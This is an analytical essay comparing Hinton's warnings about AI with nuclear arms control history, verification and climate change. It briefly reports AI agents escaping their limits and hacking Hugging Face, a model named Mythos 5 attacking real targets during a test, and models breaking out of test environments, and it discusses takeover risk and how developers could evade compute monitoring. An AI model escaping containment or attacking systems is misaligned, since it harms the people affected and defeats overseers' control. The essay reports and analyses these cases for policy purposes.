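When Bartlett asked Hinton to compare AI with the atomic bomb, Hinton talked about the technologies and not about himself. He said the bomb was good for only one thing and was obviously dangerous, while AI is useful in healthcare, education and almost every industry. The two men also differ in an important way, because Oppenheimer knew from the start that he was making a weapon, while Hinton wanted to understand how brains learn and for most of his career had good reason to expect any applications of his work to be largely beneficial.

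Oppenheimer also had more control than Hinton did. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, was a secret wartime state programme that the president could have cancelled, and Oppenheimer ran its main weapons laboratory. Neural networks came out of decades of open research in many universities and companies, and nobody could have called it off. In this respect, Oppenheimer's closest counterparts today are the heads of the large AI companies.

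Oppenheimer and Hinton also gave their warnings at different stages. In June 1945 Oppenheimer sat on a panel of scientists that saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb on Japan, and he warned the public after the war. Hinton is warning before the event he fears, when people can still prevent it, but this makes him much easier to dismiss. After Hiroshima nobody needed persuading that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. Hinton has no such event to point to, so Huang can say that the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero.

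Oppenheimer's advice against the hydrogen bomb is a closer parallel, because he gave it before the weapon existed. Truman overruled it within three months, and it later counted against Oppenheimer at the hearing. Hinton has faced no comparable consequences for speaking out.

Joan Hinton, a cousin of Geoffrey Hinton's father, was a physicist at Los Alamos who rejected the bomb more completely than Oppenheimer did and later moved to China. Geoffrey Hinton told Bartlett that she was angry about the dropping of the bomb. Her protest, like Oppenheimer's public warnings, came after it was used.

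Hinton resembles the physicist Leo Szilard more than Oppenheimer. The New Yorker recounts that Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". In July 1945, he organised a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before publishing the surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. About 70 scientists signed it, but it never reached the president. Yet Szilard had also helped to start the American bomb project by getting Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in 1939, because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

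## Nuclear weapons and climate change as comparisons

Fear of rivals, like the fear Szilard felt, now drives the race to build AI, but Hinton hopes rivals can still cooperate against a shared danger. At an MIT Technology Review conference in May 2023, he said the United States and China should be able to work together to prevent an AI takeover, because everyone would lose from it, as they would from a nuclear war.

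In his Shanghai speech of July 2025, Hinton said he did not expect governments to cooperate on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons or fake videos, because they want to use these against each other. But he argued that no government wants to lose control to AI, so a country that learned how to prevent this would be glad to tell the others. As a precedent, he cited the United States and the Soviet Union, which cooperated to avoid nuclear war at the height of the Cold War.

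Hinton proposed a network of institutes in different countries that would study how to make AI benevolent and share what they found. Each country could keep secret whatever made its own systems more intelligent. Klyman and Piliero (2024) give an encouraging precedent in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. American officials shared with the Soviet Union the idea of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Knowing about such a lock is little help in building a better bomb. Safety and capability are harder to separate in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback came partly from researchers worried about safety, but it also helped turn language models into successful products. A government might hesitate to share a safety technique that would also improve its rival's models.

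### The incentive to race

Hinton's hope assumes that governments which dread the same outcome will act to prevent it. Suppose a government values a lead over its rival at V, would lose L in a takeover, and thinks that racing raises the chance of a takeover by q. If it considers only its own gains and losses, it will race whenever

V > qL.

Even if L is 100 times V, the government will race as long as it estimates that q is below 1%. Two governments could fear a takeover equally and still race, because each thinks its own contribution to the danger is small. Starting a nuclear war offered no comparable gain, since the other side would almost certainly have fired back.

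The superpowers avoided a nuclear war, but they kept building weapons until the world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. They could own those weapons without using them, whereas Hinton fears that a sufficiently capable AI would be dangerous even if nobody decided to use it as a weapon. The nuclear precedent is therefore not very reassuring, because both sides kept building.

### Checking that the other side complies

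Arms control means agreements between rival states to limit, inspect or ban weapons. These agreements usually need verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had unusually thorough verification. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and exchanged lists of the missiles and their locations. Inspectors visited the listed sites to count the missiles, watched the other side destroy them, and returned at short notice to look for more. Each country could make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all.

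The hardest site to monitor was a factory at Votkinsk in Russia, which had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the permitted SS-25. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike, so American inspectors watched the factory gate around the clock for 13 years, measuring shipments large enough to hold an SS-20 and later X-raying them. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a plant in Utah. By the middle of 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

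Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023 that AI was different from nuclear weapons because there was no way of knowing whether companies or countries were working on it in secret. This seems too pessimistic about the largest systems. As Klyman and Piliero note, training an advanced model takes specialised chips, much as making a bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. A data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws roughly 140 megawatts including cooling, as much as a small city, which makes it hard to hide from satellites.

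Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of a model's weights during training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat parts of the run to check that it produced those snapshots.

A developer could still try to hide by splitting 100,000 chips among a hundred sites. Each site would draw only 1.4 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data centre, though training would be slower. Better methods also reduce the number of chips needed. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing required for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued for four years, a job that once took 100,000 chips would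 take about 1,600. Monitoring could probably reveal a race to build the most capable system, but it couldn't keep any fixed level of ability out of reach for long. Monitoring also helps little once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone can copy them.

Hinton's proposed network of institutes largely avoids this problem. A country that adopts a good safety technique benefits from it even if its rival cheats, so countries don't have to inspect each other. But sharing safety research doesn't slow the AI race.

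### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Klyman and Piliero think the differences between AI and nuclear technology matter more than the similarities. Making a bomb involves steps that a civilian power station doesn't need, such as enriching uranium to bomb grade, whereas the same AI system might help one person design a drug and another make a neurotoxin. Private companies also dominate AI, having built 51 notable models in 2023 while governments built two. The article therefore recommends rules on behaviour, like the agreement that restrained dangerous manoeuvres by American and Soviet ships without limiting the ships themselves. Such rules are sensible for preventing misuse, but a government's promise to behave well is less useful against an AI that its own developers can't control.

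*Today's AI Threat*, a paper from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, objects to the comparison with nuclear war itself. It criticizes the Statement on AI Risk of May 2023, a single sentence signed by Hinton and hundreds of others, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". The paper argues that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous. It suggests nuclear winter as a better model, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail around the world. This fits the slow damage that disinformation does to public trust. It also fits Hinton's argument fairly well, because a nuclear winter would starve the attacker's own people even if the enemy never fired back.

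McNamara's (2024) paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, is more favourable. McNamara recommends reciprocal risk reduction, drawing on a Cold War idea in which one side makes a small concession, announces it, and goes further only if the other side responds. This requires much less trust than a treaty. McNamara also hopes that governments could make dangerous AI practices shameful, as they did with the use of nuclear weapons.

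But the paper also lists the treaties that have failed, and nuclear arms control, which Hinton uses as his precedent, has weakened. The United States accused Russia of building a banned missile and left the INF Treaty in 2019, 18 years after the treaty's inspections ended. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

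### Cooperation in late 2026

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their Cold War hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and China are now attempting something similar for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, confirms both.

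In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two sides would also share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The arrangement doesn't limit what either country can build. Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, the V in the inequality above, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 19 November he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety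 cooperation* (2026).

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) has 420 signatories, including Hinton, who signed in October. It asks developers to keep models offline by default if the models are capable of hacking. It also calls for an international body to set standards for containing models that do need a connection, and to keep a record of failures, which developers would have to report. The letter gives this body no enforcement powers, although Reuters headlined its report *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

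The proposal is consistent with Hinton's view that states won't cooperate on cyberattacks, because the letter is about models that break out of tests by accident, and no government gains when its own laboratories lose control of their models. A body that only sets standards and records accidents is also a more realistic goal than an inspectorate like the one at Votkinsk.

### An AI "Chernobyl"

Hinton's most recent nuclear comparison is with a reactor accident. He warned of an AI "Chernobyl" in the Guardian at the start of November 2026, and Kennedy put the warning in the headline of a Channel 4 News article on 20 November. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as telling the Guardian, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." He meant an AI-powered attack that cut off electricity or brought down the financial system.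 He said people could recover from it, but it would make world leaders take notice.

In 凤凰网's *AI教父辛顿：今明年AI领域有可能发生切尔诺贝利等级的事故* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, Hinton compares an incident from that summer to Three Mile Island, the 1979 American reactor accident that released little radiation. In that incident, OpenAI's agents escaped their limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

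Chernobyl offers some support for Hinton's hope, because governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months of the explosion in April 1986. But the Soviet Union had kept quiet about the accident until monitors in Sweden detected the fallout, and an AI that escaped human control inside a laboratory would emit nothing that a neighbouring country could measure.

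A more serious difficulty is that criminals or a hostile state could cause the disaster Hinton describes, and he expects no cooperation on attacks of that kind. A government whose power grid had failed might blame a rival and build stronger AI to defend itself, which would make the race worse.

### "More urgent" than climate change

Hinton compared AI with climate change in an interview with Reuters on 5 May 2023, which The Star published as *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*. He said he would not like to devalue climate change, which he called "a huge risk too". "But I think this might end up being more urgent," he said of AI.

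Reuters kept "more urgent" in its headline. Three days later Fortune used "bigger threat" in its headline, and Daniel wrote beneath it that even climate change "doesn't compare to A.I." Fortune used "Bigger threat than climate change" again that October, as a subheading. The retelling dropped Hinton's "might" and changed his claim from urgency to size. Urgency is about how soon people must act, and size is about how much harm they will suffer if they don't, so a threat can be more urgent without being bigger. Hinton told Reuters that AI was an existential risk, so he may well have thought it the bigger danger too, but he did not say so.

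His claim about urgency was reasonable if one accepts his other beliefs. That month he estimated, without much confidence, that AI would surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, and he thought a mistake might be impossible to correct. Delay on climate change does harm more steadily. Each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so another year at the present rate of roughly 40 billion tonnes adds nearly 0.02°C. An extra year without progress on AI safety might do no harm, or it might lead to a mistake that can't be corrected.

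### How clear is the remedy?

Hinton also told Reuters that it was easy to say what to do about climate change. "You just stop burning carbon", he said, and "eventually things will be okay". He said it was not at all clear what to do about AI.

He was roughly right about temperature. Andrew MacDougall and colleagues (2020), in *Is there warming in the pipeline?*, compared climate models in which carbon dioxide emissions stop completely. Fifty years later, the average change in temperature was −0.07°C, although individual models ranged from a fall of nearly 0.4°C to a rise of 0.3°C. After emissions stop, the oceans keep warming, which tends to raise the surface temperature, but the oceans and land also keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which tends to lower it. The two effects nearly cancel. But "okay" is too generous, because temperatures would stay high for centuries and the sea would keep rising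 for even longer. People would also have to deal with methane from farming and carbon dioxide from deforestation.

Getting governments to act on climate change has been much harder than identifying the remedy. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous climate change, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990. This is a problem for Hinton's nuclear argument, because every country would lose from severe climate change and they have still cooperated poorly. An AI takeover would be a more complete loss for every government, which might make cooperation easier, but governments would first have to believe in the danger.

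Hinton also judged the two remedies by different standards. "Stop building more capable AI" is as easy to state as "stop burning carbon", but in the same interview he rejected even a six-month pause as "utterly unrealistic". Ending the use of fossil fuels would also be difficult. The best defence of his distinction is that other sources can replace the energy from fossil fuels, while the benefits he expects from advanced AI have no obvious substitute.

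### Present harms

Some critics thought that talk of existential risk drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. They objected to Hinton's priorities in general more than to his climate remark. The researcher Timnit Gebru had left Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. In May 2023 Hinton told CNN that her concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, replied in Fast Company that present harms fell hardest on groups such as women, Black people and precarious workers, and could be existential for them. That June, a *Nature* editorial also called talk of AI doomsday a distraction.

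Hinton has mostly responded by warning about both. At the Collision conference in Toronto the same month, he listed bias, unemployment and fake news among AI's dangers, alongside existential risk. Some experimental evidence supports him. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risk made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. However, the experiments measured opinions, so they don't show whether the two concerns compete for money and legislators' time, which are more limited than people's capacity for worry.

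### From "unrealistic" to slowing down

In a May 2023 tweet that Daniel quotes, Hinton advised continuing to develop AI while putting "comparable resources into making sure it's safe". He told CNN that if the United States stopped, "China wouldn't." By October 2025 he had signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

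In November 2026 Kennedy counted Hinton firmly among those who want to slow AI down. Hinton was also unconvinced by Anthropic's argument that it should carry on in case China gets there first, although he had given a similar reason against stopping in 2023. According to 凤凰网, he now recommends compulsory safety tests, outside evaluation and common international standards. He also wants AI to require approval before release, as medicines do.

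Approval before release would give developers a strong reason to invest in safety, but it could come too late. Mythos 5 attacked real targets during a test, and the signatories of the October letter were responding to other models that had escaped from test environments. Drug companies generally need permission to begin testing a new drug on people as well as to sell it. The equivalent for AI would be a licence to train or test the most capable models, which is closer to the control over development that Hinton thought unrealistic in 2023.
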